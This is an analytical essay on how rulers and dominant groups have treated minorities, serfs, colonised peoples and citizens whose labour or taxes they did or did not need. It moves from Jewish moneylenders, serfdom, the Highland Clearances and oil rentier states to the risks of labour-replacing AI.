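The argument is weakest on whether Protestants competed with Jewish lenders. No systematic records show who lent money in these cities just after the Reformation. Becker and Pascali infer that Protestants displaced Jewish lenders, based on a case study of Brandenburg and later evidence, including an 1882 census in which Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas. They also found that before the Reformation, pogroms had been more common in cities with Jewish lenders. They attribute this partly to the size of the Jewish communities there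 and partly to the fact that the comparison includes cities where no Jews yet lived. Both explanations are reasonable, but lending may also have attracted violence.

Even rulers who needed Jewish lenders did not reliably protect them. Jews often paid special taxes for protection, so a ruler had reason to let poorer townspeople attack them now and then to make them pay more. Rulers who expelled Jews often invited them back a few years later because they needed them, but the Jews who returned were still neither safe nor equal.

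The Reformation reduced borrowers' need for Jewish lenders, but it also let Protestant lenders profit from getting rid of them. A machine that took over a minority's trade would likewise reduce customers' need for the minority, but its owner would have little to gain by driving out people who could no longer compete. The German case may therefore exaggerate the danger of replacement by machines alone. It could be a better guide to a period in which AI has taken some jobs and people are fighting over the rest.

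### When people owe money to those they need

In the Russian Empire, mobs attacked Jews even though Jews did work that few others did. The law confined most Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a region along the empire's western edge, and kept them out of farming in most of the region. They made up about 11 percent of the population there but 92 percent of the grain traders and 37 percent of the moneylenders. Such groups are called middleman minorities because they connect producers with buyers or savers with borrowers.

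Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided the Pale into 576 map squares and recorded where pogroms broke out from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, a square had about a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom. Bad harvests did not raise that chance in politically quiet times, and even the great famine of 1891 passed without a wave of pogroms. The waves came when crop failures coincided with political turmoil. In 1881, for instance, assassins killed Tsar Alexander II after poor harvests, and peasants feared that his successor would bring back serfdom.

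Even when crops failed locally while grain prices were high and politics was in turmoil, the risk of a pogrom depended on what local Jews did for a living. Grosfeld and colleagues estimated that risk at about zero in grid squares where Jews made up none of the moneylenders and 18 percent of the grain traders, the lowest shares in the region, and at 12.5 percent where every moneylender and grain trader was Jewish. A large Jewish share of other occupations, including trade in goods unrelated to farming, did not raise the risk.

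Grosfeld and colleagues attribute this to how credit worked. After a bad harvest in stable times, lenders often forgave debts or extended them for another year because they expected to keep doing business with the borrowers. When war or revolution made the future uncertain, lenders had reason to demand their money at once. Peasants who had just lost their crops could not pay, and some turned to violence.

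The landowner's calculation from the theory of repeated games can describe both this case and the German one. Suppose a village owes its lender 20 and gains 8 per season from credit. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, driving the lender away costs the village future gains worth 4 × 8 = 32. This is more than the debt, so the village leaves the lender alone.

- **Others begin to lend.** The village could now get 5 of the 8 elsewhere. Losing the lender costs only 4 × 3 = 12, and an attack pays.
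- **The future becomes doubtful.** Nobody else lends, but political turmoil lowers δ to 0.6. Future seasons now count for 1.5 times one season's gain instead of 4, so losing the lender costs 1.5 × 8 = 12, and an attack pays again.

The example leaves out conscience and punishment, either of which might stop the villagers. But it does show why lenders are in more danger than cobblers. People who attack either one lose a source of shoes or credit, but attacking a lender may also cancel their debts.

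Lawlessness while the police were busy elsewhere does not explain the pogroms before 1917 well. The state punished rioters in the first two waves, and the results for that period do not reflect a general rise in theft, murder or arson. Simple scapegoating does not fit well either, because people looking for any Jews to blame would have had no reason to spare places where Jews worked as tailors.

But Jews did not enter these occupations at random, and they may have become lenders in places that were already hostile to them. Grosfeld and colleagues checked this using earlier attacks on Jews and the places where antisemitic books had appeared, and found no sign that it explained their results. They also got similar results when they compared neighboring squares. The link between occupation and violence is fairly solid, but the debt explanation is less certain because they inferred it from when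 and where pogroms occurred.

### Playing on the same team

All these studies look back at people who had lived beside each other for generations, so it is hard to separate the effect of need from that of familiarity. Sports can help separate them, because teammates need one another to win and opponents do not. In *Types of Contact* (2021), Matt Lowe randomly assigned young Indian men to cricket leagues or to a comparison group that did not play. He also randomly assigned the players to teams of one caste or several. Chance also determined the castes of their opponents.

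Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favored their own caste less. They also did better in a later trading exercise, in which caste loyalty could prevent a profitable exchange. Playing against men from other castes generally had the opposite effect, so the effect of contact depended on whether the men were helping each other or competing. This agrees with Jha's results, although a shared wish to win a match is a much weaker bond than depending on each other for a living.

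Salma Mousa ran a similar experiment in northern Iraq, reported in *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020). She randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian soccer teams or to teams that included Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. They were also more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

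The effect was largely limited to the football field. Having Muslim teammates did not make players much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes toward Muslims in general did not consistently improve. This was a hard test, because a football season is short and the players had recently lost their homes to a group that claimed to act for Islam. But the result suggests that people can come to value the outsiders they rely on without becoming more tolerant of the group those outsiders belong to. For example, an employer who got on well with Muslim workers might not object when the government closed a mosque in another city.

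### Does independence make people more tolerant?

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) that dependence makes people less tolerant. They draw on surveys of values from dozens of countries. On their account, people who are unsure of surviving stay close to their own group and its rules. Higher incomes, education and welfare states free people from relying on family and village, so they care more about choosing how to live and are more willing to let others choose too. Richer societies do tend to be more accepting of homosexuality, for example.

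If this is right, AI that gave everyone a secure income could make people more tolerant. Comparisons between countries cannot settle the matter, since rich countries also tend to have more effective courts and longer experience of democracy. The kind of independence also matters. People in rich countries rely on the work of more strangers than a subsistence farmer does, through markets and taxes, but they no longer depend on a few particular people who can punish them for being different.

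Growing rice in flooded fields takes far more labor than growing wheat, and rice farmers have to share water and often help one another at planting and harvest. Thomas Talhelm and Alexander English reported in 2020 that places with a history of rice farming have stricter social norms, both within China and around the world. A farmer who offends the neighbors may get no help transplanting seedlings.

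Rice regions also differ from wheat regions in climate and history. Talhelm and Xiawei Dong addressed this in a 2024 study of two state farms in northwestern China, where the government had assigned people to grow rice or wheat more or less by chance. The rice farmers were less individualistic and favored friends over strangers more strongly. Two farms are a small sample, but the result makes it more plausible that shared labor itself binds people to their group.

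These findings are compatible with the evidence from India and Germany because the people involved needed different things from one another. Rice farmers need their neighbors to turn up on time, keep to the water schedule and return favors, so they watch how their neighbors behave. A customer needs only the seller's goods or loans, and can get them without caring about the seller's religion. Depending on other people's work can therefore protect outsiders who have a useful trade, but it can also put pressure on insiders to conform.

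The same arrangement can even have both effects. In medieval Calicut, a port on India's southwestern coast, Hindus who sailed offshore risked losing their caste. This rule restricted Hindus, but it also helped preserve Muslims' useful role as shippers by keeping Hindus from competing with them.

The Bohras show the same thing from the minority's side. Their religious leader influences what work many members choose, which helps keep them in trades that complement their neighbors'. Jha repeats the story of a Bohra in Mombasa, Kenya, who had a struggling hardware store and wanted to sell food instead. The leader told him to stay in hardware, and he obeyed. If machines did all this work, a shopkeeper like him would have less reason to obey his leader, and his neighbors would have less reason to want him there.

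## What have the powerful done with people whose labor they did and did not want?

Needing people's labor gives the powerful a reason to keep those people alive and nearby, but much less reason to treat them well if they cannot leave. A shopkeeper whose neighbors need his goods can threaten to close the shop. Serfs and slaves could not make such a threat, even though their masters lived on their work.

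### Why scarce workers became serfs

Before 1550 Russian peasants were free to leave their landlords. A hundred years later the law tied them, as serfs, to an estate or its owner. Workers were scarce in Russia throughout this period. Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, argued that peasants lost their freedom because of this scarcity, even though it ought to have helped them.

Suppose a peasant family can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on free land. A landlord who wants to hire the family must offer at least 10 sacks, and if his own land is no better, he has nothing left. But if a law forbids the family to leave and they can survive on 4 sacks, the landlord can take the other 6.

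Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live on rents. The Russian government was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it made them landowners by giving them estates and expected the peasants to support them. But after Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, peasants fled there to escape high taxes, Tatar raids and the terror of Ivan the Terrible. Magnates lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

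The same reasoning explains how slavery might end even if nobody objected to slavery. If the population grows until land is scarce, hungry people will work for the 4 sacks it takes to feed a serf, so a landlord gains nothing by owning workers. Domar wrote that slaves in such a society "become free provided they stay poor".

Domar admitted that plentiful land does not produce serfdom by itself, since a government has to stop the peasants from leaving. He also had trouble explaining why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death made workers scarce there from 1348. He suspected that the landowners could not agree to restore it, because those who had lost the most peasants would have wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

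*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains coercion with a model in which an employer can use both wages and "guns", meaning anything that makes it worse to refuse the job or run away, such as guards, confiscated papers or courts that favor the employer. Workers accept the job if it is at least as good as their best alternative minus the harm the employer can do them for refusing or leaving. The employer pays them only when the work succeeds, which is more likely the harder they try.

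If guards make running away worse for a worker by the equivalent of 1 unit of pay, the employer can pay 1 unit less each time the work succeeds. This saves 0.5 units on average if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds nine times out of ten. More effort makes success more likely, so force saves more for employers who want more effort, and they want more effort when the product is valuable. Workers with better alternatives elsewhere are harder to hold, so employers settle for less effort from them and use less force.

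It follows that coerced workers are worse off under a more productive employer, who has more to gain from force. Domar noted that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fiber from seeds, greatly increased the profits of American slavery. A machine that makes people's work more valuable may therefore harm them if they cannot refuse to do it. The farmhand in the earlier example was safer with such a machine, but he could refuse to come back.

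Labor scarcity has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to force them to work. It also raises wages in the places they might escape to. In the model, coercion increases if the first effect is larger and decreases if the second is.

Suppose a serf's work is worth 10 to the lord and the serf could get 4 by running away, a gap of 6. If a plague raises the value of the work to 12 and what the serf could get by running away to 9, the gap falls to 3 and lords use less force. If the plague instead raises the first to 14 and the second only to 5, the gap grows to 9 and lords use more force.

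Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe after the Black Death resembled the first case, because peasants had better opportunities elsewhere, particularly in towns. When population fell in eastern Europe, cities there were few and weak, western buyers were paying well for grain, and lords imposed what historians call the second serfdom.

This account fits the known history but was proposed without a test. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tests it in one serf society, using records of 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that more land per worker led to more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. So Domar was right about Bohemia, where even scarce workers had little chance of escaping.

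### Wanting the land without its people

In other places the strong wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that this distinguished settler colonies, such as Australia and the United States, from colonies that depended on native labor. Settlers came to stay and needed the land, which led to what Wolfe called a "logic of elimination". It included killing and expulsion, and also assimilation, which left individuals alive but ended the group's existence as a separate people with a claim to the land.

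Spanish Peru is a well-documented example of a colony whose rulers wanted native people's labor. From 1573 to 1812, the authorities made more than 200 native communities send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. The work was dangerous, and mercury poisoned many of the miners. But the economist Melissa Dell has argued that the Spanish state kept large landowners out of these districts so that they would not compete with the mines for workers. The villagers therefore kept more of their own land.

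The Cherokee of the southeastern United States had no such protection. They were successful farmers with a written constitution, and some of them owned plantations and slaves. Wolfe argues that this success made Georgia's officials more eager to remove them, because their farms and constitution were signs that they meant to stay. In 1838 and 1839 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west of the Mississippi, and perhaps 4,000 died.

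Georgia's planters wanted workers, but they did not need Native Americans' labor because they had enslaved Black people. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) treats the removal of the southern tribes and plantation slavery as two parts of one process. The government forced some 70,000 Native Americans off their land, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people into the region to farm it. Enslaved people were valuable property, so their owners took care to keep them alive, though they did not treat them kindly. The enslaved population kept growing after slave imports stopped in 1808, while the Native population fell until about 1900.

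Settlers usually first tried to get native people to work for them. They gave up in most places because disease killed so many and the survivors could escape to relatives nearby. The founder of New Orleans proposed exchanging local captives for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because neither group could easily run away in a strange country. Colonists in Fiji called the Fijians unfit for labor and brought in South Asians to replace them, but planters in Queensland found that Fijians shipped to Australia worked very well.

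A good outside option helped peasants in western Europe because their lords had few other people to replace them with. It did little for Native Americans, because settlers who couldn't hold them as workers could import other people. Being hard to coerce therefore keeps people safe only if they are also hard to replace.

Wolfe's division between two kinds of colony is too sharp. He lists exceptions himself, including the Andean mines and the Australian cattle industry. Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, argues that settler colonies both exploited and eliminated native peoples, sometimes moving from one to the other. Developing Economics' *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020) similarly objects that separating settler colonies from other colonies hides how they fitted into the wider economy.

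The history of cattle stations in northern Australia supports Englert's argument. Station owners let Aboriginal families stay on ancestral land because the men, and many of the women, did skilled work for rations or very low pay. In 1966 a federal tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen must receive equal wages from the end of 1968. At about the same time, owners began to use helicopters and better fences. Many owners dismissed their workers and made the families leave. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to wages and how much to machines, but both gave owners less reason to keep the workers.

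This objection weakens Wolfe's classification more than it weakens the claim that labor matters. If the same settlers treated the same people differently once they no longer needed those people's labor, that is better evidence for the claim than a comparison between Peru and Georgia, which differed in many other ways.

### The Highland Clearances

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their own countrymen, who often shared their surname. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, a clan chief's tenants were also his soldiers, so he had reason to want many of them. After the rising of 1745, the government broke the clans' military power, and rent became more important. Sheep farmers from farther south would pay more for the land than its residents, and a few shepherds could replace whole villages.

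In the early nineteenth century, managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where they were supposed to take up fishing. The estate's agents burned houses so that the families could not return.

On the western coast and islands, landlords for a time wanted more people. Their tenants gathered seaweed and burned it to make kelp, which manufacturers used to make soap and glass, and the wars with France kept out cheaper foreign substitutes. The landlords took most of the profit. When tenants began to leave for North America, landlords pressed Parliament to pass the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803. The act set standards for emigrant ships, ostensibly for the passengers' safety, and made the voyage too expensive for many tenants.

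Kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, and in 1846 the potato crop failed. Highland landlords, who had obstructed emigration within the previous fifty years, now paid to send tenants away. Around 1850 John Gordon of Cluny shipped nearly 3,000 people from Barra, South Uist and Benbecula to Canada, some of them by force.

Not all landlords behaved like this. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan ruined himself feeding people on Skye during the famine. Tenants also eventually won protection that had little to do with the value of their work. Many got the vote in 1884, after several years of rent strikes and land occupations, and in 1886 Parliament gave secure tenure to those who had not already left.

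Domar wondered whether sheep had helped to free medieval English serfs, since sheep need much land and little labor and so leave lords with more workers than they want. They may have, but the same change can also cost free tenants their homes, as it did in the Clearances. Domar mentions Thomas More's complaint that sheep were devouring men.

### Resource income and mass killing

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, asked when a group in power would have a material reason to kill large numbers of another group. Their model predicts that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, groups are polarized, rules limit how unequally those in power can share the income, and labor productivity is low.

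A simplified example shows how a rule that income must be shared equally can give a ruling group a reason to kill. Suppose a country has 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, and earns 100 a year from oil. If the government has to share the oil income equally, the ruling group gets 60. If it killed 20 members of the other group, it would make up 60 of the remaining 80 people and get 75, a gain of 15. But it would also lose whatever it took from the victims' work.

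| Oil income | Taken from each victim's work | Gain in oil income | Loss of income from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 200 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

In the first and third rows, the killers gain. Productive workers are worth more alive, as in the second row, unless the resource income is large enough to outweigh the value of their work. A ruling group that could keep all the oil would gain nothing by reducing the number of claimants. A formal rule of equal sharing may therefore endanger people where nothing else restrains the government. Like the indebted village example, this one leaves out conscience, resistance and punishment.

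Esteban and colleagues tested the predictions with data on whole countries and on ethnic groups. The results confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, and of other key factors in the model. The group data are important because comparisons between countries alone could reflect differences in history or government.

The evidence on labor productivity needs more caution, because places where work produces little are usually poor, and poor countries have more civil wars and weaker courts for many reasons. Resource income can also pay for weapons, which would make killing easier even if labor were productive. Still, the finding about resources fits the trade-or-seize calculation, in which people are in most danger when they hold something valuable and offer little in exchange. If AI earned most of the income, people would meet both conditions to an unusual degree, since income would not depend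 on their work and they would have only legal claims to a share of it.

### Destroying labor that was useful

Governments have also expelled or killed people whose work they badly needed. Between 1609 and 1614 Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to become Christians. Moriscos made up about a third of Valencia's population, and the nobles there objected because they lived on Morisco rents. The king went ahead for reasons of religion and security, and compensated the nobles with the Moriscos' property.

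The Holocaust is the most extreme case. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked the ministry in Berlin whether he was to kill all Jews regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in arms factories. In December the ministry told him to disregard economic considerations. Germany became so short of labor that by 1944 it was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them by force. Yet on November 3 and 4, 1943, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers in the Lublin district, many of whom had been making clothing and other goods for the German army. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, feared an uprising after revolts at other camps.

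Work delayed some deaths. The ghetto in Łódź, which produced goods for the German army, outlasted every other ghetto in occupied Poland and still held about 75,000 people in the spring of 1944. The Germans then deported nearly all of them to killing centers. At Auschwitz, guards sent most people they judged unfit for work directly to the gas chambers and worked many of the others to death.

The need for labor made more difference to people whom the Nazis did not intend to exterminate entirely. By early 1942, about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. The death rate then fell, partly because Germany wanted the survivors as workers, although it still treated them brutally.

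These cases show that the powerful do not always act for material gain. They do not show that labor made no difference, since leaders who want to destroy a group even at a loss to themselves are much rarer than landlords who want a higher rent. A group's usefulness restrains people who consider what they would lose by harming it. It restrained even the Nazis, but only where they were willing to consider that loss.

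### What replacing labor would change

If machines could do everyone's work more cheaply than slaves, they would remove the economic motive for slavery. Few employers would pay to feed and guard people and pursue those who escape when a machine could do the work for less. The people most exposed to forced labor today, who do hard physical work for private employers, might gain a great deal.

While people still have to work alongside machines, the machines could make forced labor more valuable to employers, as the cotton gin did. Laws against slavery make it harder to force people to work, but employers can still hold them through debt or by confiscating their passports.

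Once machines need no human help, people with nothing worth taking would mostly risk neglect. People who live on land that someone else wants, or who are entitled to a share of a fixed income, would be in more danger. Highland landlords who no longer needed kelp workers still had to house them or pay for their passage to Canada, and which was cheaper depended on what else the land could earn.

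## How do governments treat citizens whose taxes they do not need?

Some governments already depend largely on income that most of their citizens do not help produce. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbors have at times earned more than half of their revenue by selling oil, which takes only a small part of a country's workforce to extract. These rentier states are the nearest precedent for a government funded by the profits of AI companies while its people's work is worth little.

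Political scientists developed the theory of the rentier state mainly to explain why oil-rich countries in the Middle East had grown wealthy without becoming democratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sorted their arguments into several channels, the best known of which concerns taxes. When kings in early modern England and France tried to raise taxes, their subjects demanded a say in government in return. A government that can sell oil has less need to tax its people, so it faces less of this pressure. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, rulers became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil.

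Oil money can also buy loyalty. Governments spend it on public jobs, subsidies and contracts, and people who depend on these may hesitate to complain. Some governments have replaced independent associations with official ones, which leaves fewer organizations that could lead an opposition. Oil can pay for repression too. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s helped the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

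Whether oil prevents democracy is a separate question from whether it leads rulers to neglect their people. A government that spends its oil income on hospitals may be just as undemocratic as one that spends it on secret police, but its people are far better off.

Some specialists doubt that taxes lead people to demand an accountable government. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that they ever had in the Middle East. He said heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

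### Does oil hold back democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of national output. After adjusting for income, religion, earlier democracy scores and OECD membership, he found that countries more reliant on oil were less democratic five years later. For a country with Kuwait's level of these exports, about 46 percent of output, the estimated loss was about 1.6 points.

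Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many other ways, such as colonial history, and the adjustments may not capture all of them. Comparing each country only with itself over time avoids part of this problem. When Ross made this comparison, oil no longer had a significant effect, as he mentioned in a footnote.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) uses data going back to 1800 to examine how democracy changed as resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to decline in 8 of them and increase in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries found no harm to democracy, and many suggested that resources had helped it.

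Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in the most important reply, *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits until the late 1960s. Governments then nationalized the oil fields or demanded better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have begun protecting them only around then.

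From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had studied resource-rich countries without a proper comparison group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much faster.

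The effect was modest, however. In one version of Andersen and Ross's analysis, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. These averages may be too low because they include democracies, which oil seems to affect little. Even so, Andersen and Ross estimated that oil explained only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also lacked the data to prove that nationalization was the cause.

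By 2015, when Ross reviewed the subject in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, there were hundreds of studies. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled the results of 29 of them and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy that varied by region and by a country's institutions. Pooling reduces the influence of any single study, but it cannot correct mistakes the studies share. For example, many of them dropped countries with missing data, and dictatorships are more likely to have such gaps.

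The evidence that oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that democracy scores rose after oil prices did. They argue that higher prices raise national income and that richer countries tend to be more democratic. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found signs in simple comparisons that oil weakens democracy, but the result depended on which other factors the analysis accounted for.

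The effect of finding oil seems to depend a great deal on what a country was like before. In *Oil Discoveries and Democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared how democratic countries were after their biggest oil discoveries with estimates of how democratic they would have been without them. Democracy was 8 percent lower on average, but it did not change significantly in India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic.

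Oil money has probably helped dictatorships last since the 1970s while doing much less damage to established democracies. Oil had little effect earlier, when foreign companies took the profits, which suggests that the effect depends on how much of the money the government controls. But a ruler with oil money can cut taxes, hire supporters and pay the police at the same time, so these studies provide little evidence about which of these keeps him in power.

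### What people do when a government starts to tax them

In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo set out to collect property tax throughout the city of Kananga, where most people had never paid a formal tax. It agreed to choose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods its collectors would visit first. There, the collectors went door to door, registered the owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

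Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), used this campaign to test whether taxes make people demand more from a government. The government held public meetings about taxes and spending and put out a box for anonymous comments on its performance. The share of people who attended a meeting or submitted a comment was about 5 percentage points (31 percent) higher in the taxed neighborhoods. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so few people are likely to have done it out of curiosity alone.

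Only 11.6 percent of owners in the taxed neighborhoods paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Owners who had been registered as taxpayers were more likely to take part, but those who paid were no more likely to do so than those who did not. Weigel concludes that many people were bargaining, because they offered to pay in future if the government gave them better services or more of a say. One person complained that erosion was threatening the neighborhood while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?"

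The campaign may also have made the government look more capable, and so more worth talking to. People in the taxed neighborhoods thought the government had more revenue and wasted less of it. Weigel finds the evidence for bargaining stronger but thinks both explanations may have contributed.

This is better evidence than the comparisons between oil states because taxation was assigned at random. But the experiment tested only the half of the theory about citizens, not whether officials gave people more of what they asked for. It also measured people's reaction to their first contact with a tax collector. ICTD, a research center on taxation in poorer countries, has cautioned that the effect might fade as people get used to being taxed. Weigel saw no sign of fading over the eight months, on average, before he measured participation.

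AI would also work in the opposite direction, by making existing taxes unnecessary. People who have voted, sued and complained for generations might keep doing so after their tax bills stop. But they would lose the threat of refusing to pay, which was behind the question in Kananga, because a government that doesn't need the money can ignore them.

### Why some oil states are generous

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor around 1970, and both later earned about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Each had an autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

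These figures from *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) are not strictly comparable. Child deaths normally include all deaths before age five, and infant deaths only those before age one, so the true gap may be even wider. Part of the gap comes from Oman's head start, since it was already exporting oil in 1971, while Equatorial Guinea began large-scale production only in the 1990s. Still, Equatorial Guinea had more than a decade of oil wealth before 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of it.

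Oman's rulers were not always generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil money began to arrive in the 1960s, spent 75 percent of the 1968 budget on defense, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people." The gloomier theories of oil states predict this behavior, since an educated population was of little use to him and might cause trouble.

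Fear of revolution changed the policy. A rebellion that had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 became openly Marxist and aimed to free the whole country, and another movement began to organize in the north. In July 1970 the Sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support, and within days he was planning schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

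Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. They identified countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime, and estimated how each would have developed without that threat by combining data from countries that faced none. In oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Access to education and health care also became more equal.

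Threats did not have this effect everywhere. Countries with little oil showed no consistent improvement, presumably because they could not afford both soldiers and schools. Separatist movements did not lead to improvement either, perhaps because people who want their own state are hard to win over with welfare. The results held for left-wing movements but not for the smaller group of religious and right-wing ones. Repression increased after threats of every kind, so rulers seem to have used welfare alongside force.

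Other influences on countries that face a revolution are hard to rule out, and there are few oil-rich cases. But the evidence from Oman makes the explanation convincing, because confidential British records show that Qaboos privately called development important to the country's stability. The finding also fits the distinction between gain and fear as reasons for rulers to treat people decently. Oil left Qaboos with little to gain from an educated workforce, but he still had to fear the people. Rulers might stop fearing revolts if machines did their fighting.

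Oman's government has continued to provide generous services even though the revolutionary movements that had threatened it virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs are hard to take away because cuts give opponents something to rally around.

A small population makes generosity easier. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf states that were rich in oil and short of workers all built generous welfare systems, while countries with plenty of workers had a more mixed record.

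In the richest Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work. Citizens make up about a third of the population in Kuwait and about a tenth in the United Arab Emirates, and most employed citizens work for the government. Citizens receive secure salaries, housing and free health care, even though their labor matters much less than that of foreigners. Foreign workers have few rights and can seldom become citizens. The need for their labor has not protected them much, because employers can usually replace them with others from abroad.

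The political scientist Michael Herb compared Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). Kuwait's elected parliament was unusually strong for the region and used its power to defend public jobs and benefits. It often obstructed business projects because citizens gained little from private companies staffed by foreigners. The Emirates had no such parliament, and ruling families with large business interests pursued rapid growth, bringing in so many foreigners that citizens became a small minority. Herb attributes Kuwait's parliament largely to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when it became independent in 1961. That threat gave the emir a reason to seek his people's support.

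Kuwait is an exception to the idea that people who pay no income tax cannot get a say in government, but that say has been easy to take away. Emirs closed the parliament from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992, and in May 2024 another emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their salaries and benefits but lost the means to object if a later ruler cut them.

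Norway has avoided both neglect and dictatorship. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. It now saves its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway shows that a good government can handle a large windfall, but its government never stopped needing its people, who still work and pay high taxes. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue.

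### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (April 2025), applies the lesson of oil states to AI. It builds on an earlier essay Laine wrote as L Rudolf L, which argued that labor-replacing AI would leave rulers with little reason to invest in people.

Governments pay for most schools, and Drago and Laine argue that they do so largely because educated workers are productive. If that stops being true, governments may stop paying teachers. Teachers could then lose their jobs even though many parents will want a human to teach their children, even if a machine could do it better.

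Drago and Laine also propose looking at where a government gets its revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the revenue of the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplies about 75 percent. As a government gets a larger share of its revenue from AI companies, the way Saudi Arabia does from oil, it depends less on its people's work. This is a useful sign, although Norway and Oman show that it doesn't predict how a government will spend the money.

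AI would be worse than oil in one respect, because it could make educating citizens unprofitable for the ruler. Olson's ruler collects a third of any rise in people's income. If a school costs $1 million and raises that income by $4 million, the ruler gets back about $1.33 million. A ruler with oil needs the extra money less and may think educated people dangerous, as Sultan Said did, but the school still makes a profit. If AI can do the graduates' work, however, the school might raise their income by only $600,000, and the ruler would get back $200,000 and lose $800,000.

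Oil states also need people in ways that a state with AGI might not. They need workers to run the wells, the ministries and the police. Drago and Laine point out that rulers also have a long-term reason to develop other industries, because oil will run out one day. Saudi Arabia has tried to do so, and has loosened some of its restrictions on women at the same time. AI will not run out, so the rulers of a state with AGI would not have this reason. But until robots can do most physical work, a country with advanced AI would still need far more of its citizens' labor than Kuwait does.

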